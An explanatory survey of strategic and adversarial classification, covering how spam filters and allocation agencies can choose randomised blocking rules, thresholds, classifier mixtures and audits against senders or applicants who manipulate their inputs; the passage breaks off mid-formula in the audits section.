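# Separating learning from adversarial reasoning in strategic classification and decision-making

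## What does it mean to separate learning from adversarial reasoning?

Strategic classification studies automated decisions about people who can change what the decision-maker sees. A bank scores loan applications, a university ranks candidates, and a mail provider filters spam, and in each case someone has a reason to alter the input. When that person is an attacker, the problem is usually called adversarial classification. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) describes this as learning to tell good inputs from malicious ones when the adversary can manipulate the malicious ones to escape detection.

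A decision-maker has to learn from past data what the cases look like, and also allow for the cases changing once a rule is in force. Separating learning from adversarial reasoning means doing these one after the other. The decision-maker first fits the model as if nobody would ever react to it, then uses everything known about the reaction to choose what to do with the model's predictions. The alternative is to build the reaction into the learning itself.

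### A spam filter and a sender

Suppose a mail provider has a few thousand old emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. These are its labelled data. A learner is an algorithm that turns labelled data into a predictive model (also called a classifier). For a new message x, the model gives a score p(x), the estimated probability that x is malicious. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest learners, counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and treats the words as independent within each class. The score then depends on a sum with one number per word, the logarithm of how many times more likely the word is in spam than in legitimate mail. The word "cheap" raises the sum and "phonology" lowers it.

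To turn a score into a decision, the provider needs a decision rule q(x), the probability that it blocks x. Usually q is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, and the threshold depends on how heavily each kind of mistake is penalized. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) gave their filter one point for each email it classified correctly, and deducted one point for each spam message let through and ten for each legitimate message blocked. If p is the probability that an email is spam, blocking it has an expected value of p − 10(1 − p) and delivering it has an expected value of (1 − p) − p, so blocking is better when p exceeds 11/13, or about 0.85. Raising the penalty for blocking legitimate mail to 1,000 raises the threshold to about 0.998, with no change needed to the word counts.

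If the sender finds out that the filter will block his message, which scores 0.97, he can rewrite it. A manipulation is a change people make to their features to change the decision, and the manipulation cost c(x, x') is what it costs someone with true features x to present features x' instead. This cost need not be money. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) points out that a spammer can easily delete the link to his malware, but the message is then worth much less to him. Adding harmless words has a lower cost. In the simplest version of the 2004 model, each added word costs one unit and a delivered spam message is worth 20.

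What will he do? On the logarithmic scale his message sits about 1.8 above the threshold. If every word borrowed from a linguistics discussion takes off 0.5, four words are enough: the score falls to about 0.81, the message goes through, and he has paid 4 for something worth 20. This is his best response, the choice that serves a player best given what the other has committed to. In general he picks the x' that maximises

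v · (1 − q(x')) − c(x, x'),

where v is the value of delivery. If even the cheapest disguise costs more than v, he leaves the message alone and the filter blocks it. Finding the cheapest disguise can be a hard computational problem when different changes have different prices. With equal prices it is trivial, since he just adds the most innocent-looking words first.

### Who moves first

The standard model of this encounter is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds after seeing that commitment. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, sets out the order of play. Nature draws a person's true features x, and the decision-maker announces a rule without having seen x. The person, who knows both the rule and x, then chooses the best x' to present, and the decision-maker sees only x'. Hardt and colleagues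 score the rule by how often its classification of x' matches the true label of x.

Hardt and colleagues defend the assumption that the spammer can read the filter's rule. They argue that secrecy is fragile because details leak, outsiders can work out a good deal by watching which inputs get through, and regulation requires openness for some public uses. The assumption is still more cautious than realistic, since, as Podimata concedes, people seldom have full information about the rules they face.

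Dalvi and colleagues used a different order. Their filter starts out naive, the sender best-responds to it, and the provider then corrects for that response while the sender still believes he faces the original filter. This works well for a round. When they repeated the game with a sender who could only add words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The sender would add a batch of innocent words until they became common in spam and stopped helping him. He then dropped them, they came to look innocent again, and he went back to them. A provider who commits first with the reaction in mind tries to avoid this cycle by choosing a rule that still does well after the sender's best response to it.

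### Why test accuracy says little

People usually judge a classifier by holding back some of the labelled data and counting how often the model classifies it correctly. That count is a fair estimate of future accuracy as long as future messages come from the same distribution as the held-back ones. This condition fails once senders react to the classifier, because the messages they send then depend on the decision rule. The same model can therefore receive quite different messages under two different thresholds.

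The gap can be large. In their 2004 experiments, Dalvi and colleagues used 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. On unaltered mail, with the penalty for blocking legitimate mail set at ten, naive Bayes let through 94 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones, an accuracy of about 97%. When the simulated sender could add up to 20 words, naive Bayes let through all 481 spam messages. Its accuracy was still about 83%, because most of the mail was legitimate. The version that corrected for the sender's response let through 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail, but it was tested against a sender whose costs and strategy it had exactly right.

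Hardt and colleagues tested their own method under less favorable conditions. In 2015 they took 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and trained a support vector machine (a standard classifier, here one that separates the classes with a linear boundary). Its accuracy fell as they allowed more gaming. Their own rule became more accurate than the support vector machine after only a small amount of gaming, even when they deliberately gave it a wrong cost function. In both studies a formula generated the manipulation, so the results show what a calculating spammer could do rather than how real spammers behaved. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) still starts from the premise that deployed models are vulnerable to manipulated inputs, and it demonstrates attacks on linear, logistic and polynomial models.

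Test accuracy can also rank two models in the wrong order. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, a school finds that the number of books in a household predicts how well a child will do. A model that uses this number will score better on old data than one that ignores it, but can do worse once parents hear about it and buy books that no one reads. A learner that keeps adjusting as the data drift is not enough either because, as Dalvi and colleagues observe, such learners allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

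### Attackers and applicants

In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vorobeychik (2023) argues that nearly all common versions of the spammer's problem and the school applicant's problem are mathematically identical. In both, someone with features x looks for a change that fits within a budget and moves the model's output to the result they prefer. Replacing "deliver" with "admit" turns the spammer's formula above into the applicant's. The formula doesn't include motive, so it doesn't distinguish a spammer doing what the provider exists to prevent from a parent buying books to get a school place for a child who may well deserve one. The two literatures also favour different cost functions: security uses distances between x and x', while admissions uses differences between the costs of two states. Vorobeychik attributes this mostly to convention and mathematical convenience.

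Some of the distinctions people draw are weak. Hardt and colleagues distinguish their work from earlier zero-sum models, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because a good student's admission to a good college benefits both. They count the 2004 spam game as zero-sum, which isn't quite right. Dalvi and colleagues give each side its own payoffs, and the effort a spammer puts into padding his message is a loss to him but no gain to the provider.

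The two settings do differ in other ways. In the spam model, legitimate senders never alter their mail, while most work on applicants lets everyone respond to the rule, including qualified people it would wrongly reject. An email provider can deliver any number of good emails, but when a college has a fixed number of places, each applicant's result depends on what all the others do. Podimata also separates gaming, which leaves a person's true label unchanged, from improvement, which changes it. A student who studies harder to meet the admission standard has become a better student. The shared mathematics holds where the true label of x stays fixed while its appearance changes, as when a spammer adds four words about phonology to an advertisement for pills.

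### How much of the learner stays untouched

"Leaving the learner alone" can mean several things, which the term "black box" does not distinguish. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the mail provider can change.

Suppose the provider has bought a finished filter from someone else and can only submit messages and read off p(x). The filter is then a black-box model, meaning a trained model used only through its predictions. The provider can still choose q(x). It can move the threshold, block some messages only part of the time, or pass doubtful ones to a human. It can also get the score of a message nobody sent, such as the incoming one with the linguistics words removed. This is separation in the strict sense, because the model was trained without regard to the adversary and only the decision rule takes him into account.

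A provider with its own training data can go further without changing the algorithm. It can write the disguised messages that spammers would send, label them as spam, add them to the training data and run the same learner again. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, offer a retraining scheme of this sort that is meant to make any learning algorithm more robust. The provider is using a black-box learner, which is an algorithm used unchanged on data that someone has chosen with the adversary in mind. The added messages still change the resulting model, so that "phonology" no longer counts so heavily in a message's favour. Retraining a black-box learner in this way is therefore already robust learning, meaning training that builds the adversary's expected response into the learner's objective, data or constraints.

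The most thorough approach is to change the algorithm or its objective so that it minimises error on messages as they will look after the sender has responded to the model. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) does this by building the adversary's behaviour into an optimisation program. This requires the provider to control all of training.

These differences determine how a result can be used. A proof that an unchanged algorithm does well when trained on suitably altered data doesn't help a provider who cannot retrain. If a bought-in model fails whatever q(x) the provider chooses, that doesn't show that ordinary learning algorithms must be replaced, because the same algorithm might do well when trained on other data.

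### Where the question came from

Dalvi and colleagues wrote in 2004 that they knew of no systematic approach to adversaries who adapt, and their paper is the usual starting point for the field. Their method is close to separation, although they describe it as producing a new, adversary-aware classifier, which sounds like a change to the learner. They assume that the training data are clean, keep the naive Bayes word counts as they are, and correct only the final classification step. When a message x' arrives, the corrected filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that a best-responding sender would have turned into x', and uses the total in place of the original estimate for spam. This correction can't be applied to a black-box model that returns only a score p(x), because it requires knowing how common each original message is among spam.

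Most later work focused on the learner. In 2011, for example, Brückner and Scheffer applied the Stackelberg order of moves to training linear classifiers. One exception was Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), who kept the detector and randomised its threshold. Such a threshold might be the number of login attempts per second that triggers an inspection. If it is too low, staff get too many false alarms from people who have forgotten their passwords.

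A year later, Li and Vorobeychik (2015) made the proposal explicit in *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings*. They criticised existing robust learning for ignoring operational constraints, such as how many messages a security team can inspect in a day, and for allowing only deterministic decisions, so that a given message was either always blocked or never blocked. They proposed a "conceptual separation" in which learning infers what attackers would like to send, and a separate optimisation over q(x) handles evasion, constraints and randomisation. They seem to have still seen a use for robust learning, since they later co-wrote papers on a retraining scheme (2016) and evasion-robust classifiers (2018). Choi and colleagues still use the distinction when they sort defences into those that directly affect the model and those, such as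 anomaly detection, that act in the system around it.

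## How can the adversary be handled in the decision alone?

In Li and Vorobeychik's 2015 proposal, an ordinary learner supplies the scores p(x). The defender then solves an optimisation problem to find the blocking probabilities q(x) that do best after attackers respond to them, within the limits of staff and equipment.

They found that earlier robust learning ignored operational constraints and allowed only deterministic decisions. Both faults cause problems in practice. If a robust classifier flags 5,000 alerts a day and the security team can look at 200, the team still has to decide which 200. And once an attacker has found an input that a deterministic rule lets through, he can use it repeatedly. *Using Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (2016), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory where Vorobeychik worked, adds that deterministic classifiers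 are easy to reverse-engineer.

The formulation below is a reconstruction. The attacker's problem, the defender's objective and the linear program come from *Cyber Games* (Vorobeychik, 2013), a set of Sandia slides that presents an earlier version of the idea. Li and Vorobeychik added two techniques for solving the program when it is very large, a parity basis and constraint generation. The descriptions of both techniques below follow standard textbook forms.

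### What the learner supplies

The slides call the approach "Learning in a Box". The box can hold any learner, such as naive Bayes, and it outputs p(x), the probability that a malicious sender produced x.

The optimisation also treats p(x) as the probability that x is some attacker's preferred attack. If an attacker sent x in the past, when nothing stopped him, then x was presumably the attack he liked best, an inference economists call revealed preference. The defender has to know which attacks attackers prefer in order to work out what they would switch to. This is why Li and Vorobeychik describe learning as inferring what attackers prefer. The inference fails if past attackers were already evading an older filter, because p(x) then reflects the attacks they disguised to get past it, not the ones they preferred.

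### The attacker's problem

Let x be the attack someone prefers, and V(x) what it is worth to him if it gets through. If he sends x' instead, he keeps only a fraction of that value:

Q(x, x') = exp(−λ · d(x, x')).

Here d(x, x') is the distance between the two inputs, which for binary features can be the number of features he has changed, and λ says how much each change hurts him. At λ = 0 any input serves his purpose equally well. When λ is very large, only x will do. He picks the x' that maximises

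V(x) · Q(x, x') · (1 − q(x')),

and v_A(x) stands for the highest value he can reach. In the earlier spam example the sender paid a separate cost for each added word. In this version the disguise makes the attack itself less effective, so his payoff never falls below zero and he always sends something.

Vorobeychik also allows for static attackers, who reuse existing tools and templates and never adapt. Their payoff is v_S(x) = V(x) · (1 − q(x)). A share P_S of attackers is static, and a share P_A is dynamic, choosing x' as above.

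The dynamic attackers know q, an assumption that Vorobeychik lists as one to relax in future work. There is some reason to keep it, though, because Vorobeychik and Li showed in 2014 that anyone who can efficiently learn a classifier can also efficiently reverse-engineer it.

### The defender's program

Let G(x) be the value of letting a legitimate x through, and let X be a finite set of inputs. The defender chooses q to maximise

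Σ_x [ (1 − q(x)) · G(x) · (1 − p(x)) − p(x) · (P_S · v_S(x) + P_A · v_A(x)) ]

subject to

0 ≤ q(x) ≤ 1 for every x, and Σ_x q(x) ≤ c · |X|.

The first part of the sum is the value of the legitimate traffic that gets through, and the second is the expected damage from attacks. The last constraint is the inspection budget, where |X| is the number of inputs and c is the fraction of them that the defender can inspect.

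As written, this isn't yet a linear program (a problem whose objective and constraints are all linear in the unknowns, which standard software solves quickly). The trouble is v_A(x), which is a maximum over all the attacker's options. The usual remedy is to make v_A(x) an unknown as well and to require

v_A(x) ≥ V(x) · Q(x, x') · (1 − q(x')) for every x' in X.

The problem is now linear. Since v_A(x) counts against the defender, at the best solution it takes the lowest value these inequalities permit, which is the attacker's payoff from his best response.

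This works because a successful attack harms the defender exactly as much as it benefits the attacker, so the attacker always prefers whichever possible disguise harms the defender most. The game as a whole isn't zero-sum, because blocking legitimate mail hurts the defender without benefiting the attacker. When the disguise itself reduces the sender's payoff, as in the earlier spam example, he may prefer a less harmful one, and this linear program no longer describes his behaviour.

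The budget counts inputs as they were before any attacker changed them. This is harmless in this model because evasion can lower the expected number of inspections but never raise it. A disguise always makes an attack less effective, so an attacker moves from x to x' only if x' is less likely to be inspected.

If all attackers are static, each q(x) affects only its own term in the sum, and without a budget the defender should block x whenever p(x) · V(x) exceeds (1 − p(x)) · G(x). If V and G are the same for all inputs, this is a threshold on p(x) at G/(G + V), which is no longer the right rule once attackers change their inputs in response. With a budget and static attackers, Vorobeychik's rule is to rank inputs by p(x), discard those below the threshold, and block from the top until the budget runs out.

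### A case with two words

Take a batch of 100 messages and two binary features: whether a message contains "cheap" and whether it contains "phonology".

| Contains "cheap" | Contains "phonology" | Legitimate | Spam | p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 10 | 20 | 0.67 |
| no | no | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each delivered legitimate message adds 1 and each fully effective spam message subtracts 1, so G = V = 1. All the spammers are dynamic, and each word they change halves the value of the message to them (λ is about 0.69). The sums run over all 100 messages, so a common kind of message counts for more than a rare one.

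Blocking nothing scores 80 − 20 = 60. The threshold is 0.5, so the ordinary rule blocks every message that contains "cheap" but not "phonology". This rule scores 70 on the old data. But the spammers then drop "cheap" or add "phonology", get through every time, and keep half their value. The true score is 70 − 10 = 60, the same as with no filter.

Now suppose the provider blocks only half of the messages in the first row, at random, which loses 5 legitimate messages. A spammer who keeps the original wording gets through half the time, and one who changes a word always gets through but at half the value, so the 20 spammers do 10 units of damage either way. The score is 75 − 10 = 65, while no deterministic rule for these four kinds of message scores above 60. If the provider blocked more than half, the spammers would all change a word, and the extra blocking would stop only legitimate messages.

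With a budget of six inspections per 100 messages, the provider can inspect only a fifth of the 30 messages in the first row, and the score drops to 62. Blocking the whole first row would again be best if more than half of the spammers were static.

Suppose instead that "cheap" is essential to the advertisement, so spammers can disguise it only by adding "phonology". The best rule then blocks everything containing "cheap" and scores 66. It blocks even the messages with both words, although none of them has ever been spam. No threshold on p(x) could produce this rule, because p(x) is zero both for those messages and for all the mail that should go through. Randomising the threshold, as Lisý and colleagues did, doesn't help either. The linear program can single these messages out because it accounts for how spammers would disguise their advertisements. As a result, four legitimate senders have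 their mail blocked.

### Why the program becomes too large

With n binary features there are 2^n possible inputs. Two words give 4 inputs, and thirty words, a tiny vocabulary for a spam filter, give about a billion. The program has one inequality for every pair of preferred attack and disguise, so with thirty words it has about 10^18 inequalities.

In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Loiseau and Roussillon (2021) allow the defender to choose any classifier. They point out that the number of classifiers is exponential in the number of inputs, which is itself exponential in the number of features. Five binary features give 32 inputs but more than four billion deterministic classifiers, and a defender who randomised over whole classifiers would need a probability for each. If the defender instead chooses q(x), the probability of blocking message x,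 he needs only 32 numbers. He loses nothing by doing so, because an attacker cares only about the chance that his own message gets blocked.

The 2013 version dealt with size by letting X be a sample of inputs, or the current batch. This is a serious limitation, because the program then gives no q for a message outside the sample, and the attackers in the model can only imitate messages already in it. Vorobeychik called the assumption problematic and suggested looking for a family of functions with a few adjustable parameters to approximate q. The parity basis is such a family.

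### Writing the rule as a sum of parities

For a set S of features, the parity function χ_S(x) is +1 if x contains an even number of the features in S and −1 if it contains an odd number. For the empty set it is always +1. Any function of n binary features is a weighted sum of parities:

q(x) = Σ_S α_S · χ_S(x).

There are 2^n sets S, so this saves a great deal when most of the weights α_S are zero or close to it, but nothing when the rule needs all of them. A rule that depends on only k features needs at most 2^k parities, however many features there are. With thirty words, there are 466 parities that involve at most two words, compared with about a billion separate values of q.

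The two-word case shows what compression costs. The best rule there blocks half of the first row and nothing else. Written as parities it has four weights, all of size 1/8, so none of them is small enough to drop. In general, a rule that singles out one exact input is the hardest kind to compress. Suppose the provider nevertheless keeps only the constant and the parity for "cheap". The best rule of this form is

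q(x) = 1/4 − 1/4 · χ_cheap(x),

which is 1/2 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. It blocks half of all messages containing "cheap", including two of the four that also contain "phonology", and it scores 63 instead of 65. The provider has halved the number of weights and given up two points.

To choose which parities the defender should keep, Li and Vorobeychik use a new method of estimating a compact basis. A simple alternative would be to solve the program on a small sample of inputs and keep the parities with the largest weights. The defender then solves it again with only those weights as unknowns, and the attackers in the program respond to the compressed rule. A poor choice of parities therefore lowers the score the program reports, as it did here from 65 to 63, and that score already accounts for any loophole the choice leaves.

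### Adding only the responses that matter

Compression reduces the number of unknowns in q but leaves the 10^18 inequalities. Most of them are irrelevant, since a spammer who can get through by changing one word has no reason to change fifteen. Constraint generation finds the relevant ones as it goes. The defender starts with a handful of attacker responses and solves the program as if no others existed. She then works out each attacker's true best response to the resulting q. If it earns him more than the program had allowed for, she adds the corresponding inequality and solves again. She stops when no attacker can do better than the program says. (The requirement that q(x) lie between 0 and 1 for every input can be enforced in the same way.)

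In the two-word case, the defender first assumes that spammers never change anything. The program blocks the whole first row and predicts a score of 70. The spammers' best response is to change one word. Suppose the search finds the response that adds "phonology". With that response included, the program blocks everything containing "cheap" and predicts 66, but the spammers drop "cheap" and the true score is 56. With that response also included, the program blocks half of the first row, and the predicted and true scores are both 65. The defender never had to consider a spammer who changes both words.

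The predictions fall from 70 to 66 to 65 because each round adds a constraint. The best achievable score always lies between the current rule's true score and the prediction, so the gap between those two bounds how much the defender could still gain. She can stop early once the gap is small enough. Li and Vorobeychik claim only near-optimal decisions for their algorithm. If the defender has compressed q, the bound applies to the best rule that the chosen parities can express.

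The hard step is computing the best response, which is a search over 2^n possible disguises. If the search misses a good disguise, the loop can stop too soon, and the defender will believe her rule is better than it is. In the 2013 slides, Vorobeychik used the same loop to choose which steps of a multi-stage cyber attack to block, with fast heuristic searches for most rounds and an exact search at the end. That would work here too, provided the defender can run one exact search per preferred attack. In their 2018 work on robust learning, Li and Vorobeychik used constraint generation again, this time to train the classifier itself.

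### Tests on spam

Vorobeychik's slides report three experiments from 2013 on the TREC spam collection, a public set of emails. In his setup, half were spam and half were legitimate. In the first experiment, he trained on messages from 2005 and tested on messages from 2005 to 2008. The optimised q(x) improved on the baseline by 10–20%. In the second, he replaced the real spammers with simulated ones who maximised the payoff above, and q(x) improved on the alternatives by nearly 100% in some cases, even with naive Bayes supplying p(x).

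The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the simulated spammers had exactly the payoff that q was optimised against. The third experiment is the most useful of the three because it tests a defender whose model of the attacker is wrong. In one test, Vorobeychik made the defender's estimates of the attacker's parameters wrong by about 30%. In another, he made the value of a disguised attack fall polynomially with distance, while the defender expected it to fall exponentially. He reports almost no effect in either case.

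The two-word case suggests why moderate errors might do little damage. Suppose a changed word leaves the spammer 65% of his value, but the provider believes the figure is 50% and so blocks half of the first row. The provider scores 62, while the best rule would score 63.5. If the true figure is 35%, the provider scores 65 and the best rule 66.5. In both cases, the 30% error lowers the score by 1.5 points. Blocking the whole first row would score lower still, at 57 in the first case and 63 in the second.

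None of these experiments involved people trying to beat the filter. In a later Sandia report, *Using Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, Davis, Dunlavy, Vorobeychik and colleagues call the separation of prediction from operational decisions their main conceptual contribution. Their project included user studies to measure how such models perform in realistic settings. Li and Vorobeychik also report extensive experiments supporting the 2015 algorithm. The percentages above are for the 2013 version, which had neither the parity basis nor constraint generation for q.

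### Whether the two faults remain

Defenders can now randomize their decisions. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), for example, the defender randomizes among a small set of threshold classifiers. Vorobeychik and Kantarcioglu's 2018 textbook, *Adversarial machine learning*, has a section on "Decision randomization" in a chapter that is otherwise mostly about making the learner robust.

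Determinism may not always have been a fault. According to the 2023 paper *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, for any probabilistic binary classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well. This is consistent with the two-word case, where randomising gained five points, because the usual measure of adversarial risk lets the attacker make any change within a fixed limit without penalty, while the spammers here lose half their value with each word. If their first change carried no penalty, the provider's best rule would be to block nothing, which is deterministic.

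The missing operational constraints have proved more persistent. In his 2023 overview, Vorobeychik gives the standard objective of robust learning as

min_θ Σ_i max_{δ: c(δ) ≤ ε} l(f(x_i + δ; θ), y_i).

The learner picks model parameters θ to minimise the total error l on the training examples (x_i, y_i), after the attacker has made the most damaging change δ to each example that his budget ε allows. The only budget in this formula is the attacker's. Vorobeychik lists scarce resources among the things strategic classification brings to the subject, since a college has a limited number of places. But a security team that can inspect 200 alerts a day, and trains its model on the standard objective, still has to impose that limit when it decides what to do with the model's output.

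## What can randomisation and audits add to an unchanged classifier?

The linear program for q(x) sets a separate blocking probability for each kind of message and requires the adversary's cost for every disguise as an input. Simpler measures that need less information include switching at random between two ordinary classifiers, varying the threshold of a single one, and checking some cases by hand before acting on them.

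### How an attacker learns the rule

Randomising is attractive because a fixed rule is hard to keep secret. Suppose the provider's learning algorithm chooses from a class of classifiers, such as those that add up one number per word and compare the total with a threshold. The class is learnable if some algorithm, given enough labelled examples, will very probably find a member almost as accurate as the best one. Vorobeychik and Li point out that an attacker can run the same algorithm on messages he has collected, using the filter's decisions as labels.

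The attacker's problem is easier than the provider's. The provider was trying to identify spam, and perhaps no classifier in the class does that perfectly. The attacker is trying to match a classifier that belongs to the class, so an exact match exists, and with enough data he can get as close to it as he likes. Earlier proofs covered only particular kinds of classifier, such as linear ones.

The theorem assumes that the sender sees decisions on a large sample of ordinary mail. A sender who knows only what happened to his own dozen messages has much less data to learn from. In experiments on the Enron emails in 2014, Vorobeychik and Li copied both a naive Bayes filter and a support vector machine by learning from their decisions. The support vector machine was the more effective learner, so it was also better at copying a filter.

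### Mixing two classifiers

Now suppose the provider has trained two ordinary classifiers, h1 and h2. For each message, it uses h1 with probability m and h2 otherwise. On unaltered mail, their error rates are ε1 and ε2, with ε2 ≤ ε1, and they disagree on a share Δ of messages.

The attacker sees a jumble of decisions from both. His best copy is whichever classifier the provider uses more often, and the copy is wrong when the provider uses the other one and the two disagree. His error is therefore Δ · min(m, 1 − m), while the provider's own error is mε1 + (1 − m)ε2. Vorobeychik and Li give the attacker's error a weight β between 0 and 1, and choose m to maximise

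β · Δ · min(m, 1 − m) − (1 − β) · (mε1 + (1 − m)ε2).

As m rises from 0, each unit adds βΔ to the first term and costs (1 − β)(ε1 − ε2) in the second. Neither rate changes until m reaches 1/2, and beyond that point the attacker's error falls as well. So the provider should mix evenly if

Δβ > (1 − β)(ε1 − ε2),

and otherwise use only the better classifier. Intermediate mixtures are never strictly best.

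If, out of 1,000 messages, h1 alone misclassifies 125, h2 alone misclassifies 75, and both misclassify another 25, then ε1 = 0.15, ε2 = 0.10 and Δ = 0.2. The condition becomes 0.2β > 0.05(1 − β), which holds when β > 0.2. Above that weight, the provider accepts an error rate of 12.5% instead of 10% to make the attacker's copy wrong on 10% of messages.

Vorobeychik and Li found the sudden switch surprising, since one would expect the mixture to shift gradually towards the better classifier. A bigger difficulty is that β puts a value on the attacker's confusion regardless of what he does with his copy, and a provider has no obvious way to measure it. Vorobeychik and Li therefore modelled the attacks next.

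### Targeted and indiscriminate attacks

In a targeted attack, the sender crafts one message that is sure to get past one of the classifiers. If the provider uses the other, the message still gets through with probability 1 − Δ. A sender who prepares for h1 succeeds with probability m + (1 − m)(1 − Δ), and one who prepares for h2 succeeds with probability (1 − m) + m(1 − Δ). The sender chooses the option with the higher probability, so the provider does best with m = 1/2, whatever the error rates are. The sender then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, which is 90% in the example.

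That is a modest improvement on a classifier that the sender always gets past, and it shrinks if he can try again. If he submits the same message twice, he gets through at least once 95% of the time. If he can find a message that both classifiers misjudge, he always gets through.

The formula also implies that mixing protects less when the classifiers are better, because better classifiers are more alike. Two classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so Δ is at most ε1 + ε2. If each has an error rate of 1%, a targeted attack succeeds at least 99% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li take this result as a sign that looking only at targeted attacks is too narrow, not as a reason to use bad classifiers.

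Indiscriminate attacks, such as most spam campaigns, disturb a broad range of messages instead of one carefully chosen message. In the simplest version, every affected message is misclassified. If an attack on either classifier affects 30% of messages, the better classifier alone has an error rate of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 37%, while an even mixture has an error rate of 38.75% because mixing only adds the worse classifier's mistakes.

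The exception is when the attacker simply targets whichever classifier he sees more often. An even mixture can then draw him towards h1, which helps the provider if h1 is harder to attack. Vorobeychik and Li expect the two to be about equally easy to attack in practice, so they expect the provider to use h2 alone. But a small difference can be enough to favour the mixture. In the example, it is enough that an attack on h2 affects 32% of messages and an attack on h1 affects 30%. In the same version of the model, if the attacker targets whichever classifier will cause the most errors, the provider should always use h2 alone.

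In practice the two classifiers also have to differ. In their 2014 tests, Vorobeychik and Li trained one classifier on half of the features and another on the rest, then switched evenly between them. This made copying less accurate, but the benefit faded as the training sets grew, because the two classifiers came to make the same predictions.

### Randomising the threshold

A defender with only one classifier can randomise its threshold. This helps because attackers can exploit a fixed threshold. For example, a password guesser who knows the limit on login attempts will stay just below it. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný start from the classifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of attacks it detects against the share of legitimate events it flags as the threshold varies.

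In their game, the defender chooses a threshold between 0 and 1, and the attacker chooses an intensity t on the same scale. If t is no higher than the threshold, the attack succeeds and the attacker gains r(t), which rises with t. If the defender detects the attack, the attacker incurs a penalty. The defender has a background loss from false alarms and from attackers who never adapt, which depends only on the threshold. Successful attacks by adaptive attackers cause a further loss.

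Let D(t) be the probability that she sets the threshold at or below t. An attack of intensity t then earns, on average,

(1 − D(t)) · r(t) − D(t) · penalty.

In one worked example, r(t) = 1 + t and the penalty is 1. The defender can make the attacker's payoff zero at every intensity she cares about by setting D(t) = (t + 1)/(t + 2), which leaves no reason to attack. Since D(0) = 1/2, she uses a threshold of 0 half the time. The background cost is 1 − t up to t = 1/2 and rises after that, so she never sets the threshold above 1/2. She uses a threshold of 1/2 two-fifths of the time and spreads the remaining tenth over the thresholds between 0 and 1/2.

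Her average loss is about 0.78. A fixed threshold of 1/2 has a background loss of only 0.5, but adaptive attackers add 2. A fixed threshold of 0 stops them but flags all legitimate traffic, for a loss of 1. The exact optimum in this example uses infinitely many thresholds, though Lisý and colleagues prove that a modest number comes close.

They then computed equilibria for detectors from a real intrusion-detection system, with equal numbers of adaptive and non-adaptive attackers. For a detector of password guessing, the defender who commits first uses the threshold with the lowest background cost 54% of the time and a much lower threshold 13.5% of the time. The attacker responds with less than half his former intensity. Across 34 other curves from the system, this Stackelberg solution cut her costs by 5–20% compared with the best fixed threshold, and by 15% on average. In a Nash equilibrium,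 where neither side commits first and each strategy is a best response to the other, the saving averaged 9%. These 2014 calculations used assumed costs and a simulated attacker.

The low threshold flags almost 80% of legitimate events. The model includes a penalty for these false alarms but no limit on their number. A team that can inspect 200 alerts a day could not carry out this strategy, and alerts that no one investigates would do little to deter attackers.

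Lisý and colleagues also found an error in common practice. When a detector does badly at a middle threshold, engineers often replace that threshold with a random mixture of a higher and a lower one that has the same false-alarm rate and detects more attacks. This works on old data, but an adaptive attacker will aim at one of the two thresholds, and the damage can differ considerably from what the ROC curve predicts.

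### Auditing what people report

Many decisions depend partly on what people say about themselves. For example, an agency that allocates housing to homeless people may combine government records with answers to a questionnaire about alcohol and drug use. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2021) take the agency's score function as given and ask how the agency should use a limited number of audits.

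The score is f(x, z), where x is what the agency already knows and z is what the applicant reports. The resource is worth 1 to each applicant. The agency can audit at most B people, and anyone it catches lying loses the resource and pays a fine c. Lying has no other downside for the applicant.

Without audits (B = 0), applicants will all report truthfully only if the score ignores z. Otherwise some applicant could raise his score just by giving a different answer. If the questionnaire predicts who will do well in housing, ignoring it makes the allocation worse, so the agency has to choose between a less informative score and one that rewards lying. Audits can let the agency keep the original score.

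With threshold allocation, everyone who scores at least θ gets the resource. A report is suspicious if it passes the threshold but someone with the same known features x could truthfully have given answers that fail. The agency learns nothing by auditing a report that is bound to be true, and it should always audit one that is bound to be false. Estornell and colleagues prove that, for any score function, auditing all suspicious reports with equal probability minimises the most that anyone can gain by lying when everyone else is honest.

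The proof rests on the fact that all successful lies are worth the same. If the agency audits a report with probability a, a lie that passes the threshold gains

1 − (1 + c) · a,

because the liar risks both the resource and the fine. He will therefore tell whichever passing lie has the lowest chance of an audit. If the agency audits some suspicious reports less often than others, it can make the best lie less attractive by moving audits to them, until all the probabilities are equal. The score function determines which reports are suspicious, but not how to divide the audits among them. With 100 audits and 400 suspicious reports, a is 0.25, and a fine of three times the value of the resource removes the incentive to lie.

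The task is harder when there are only k places, which go to the k highest scores. A lie may win a place in some years and not in others, depending on who else applies, so lies no longer all have the same value. If

(1 + c)(B/k) ≥ 1,

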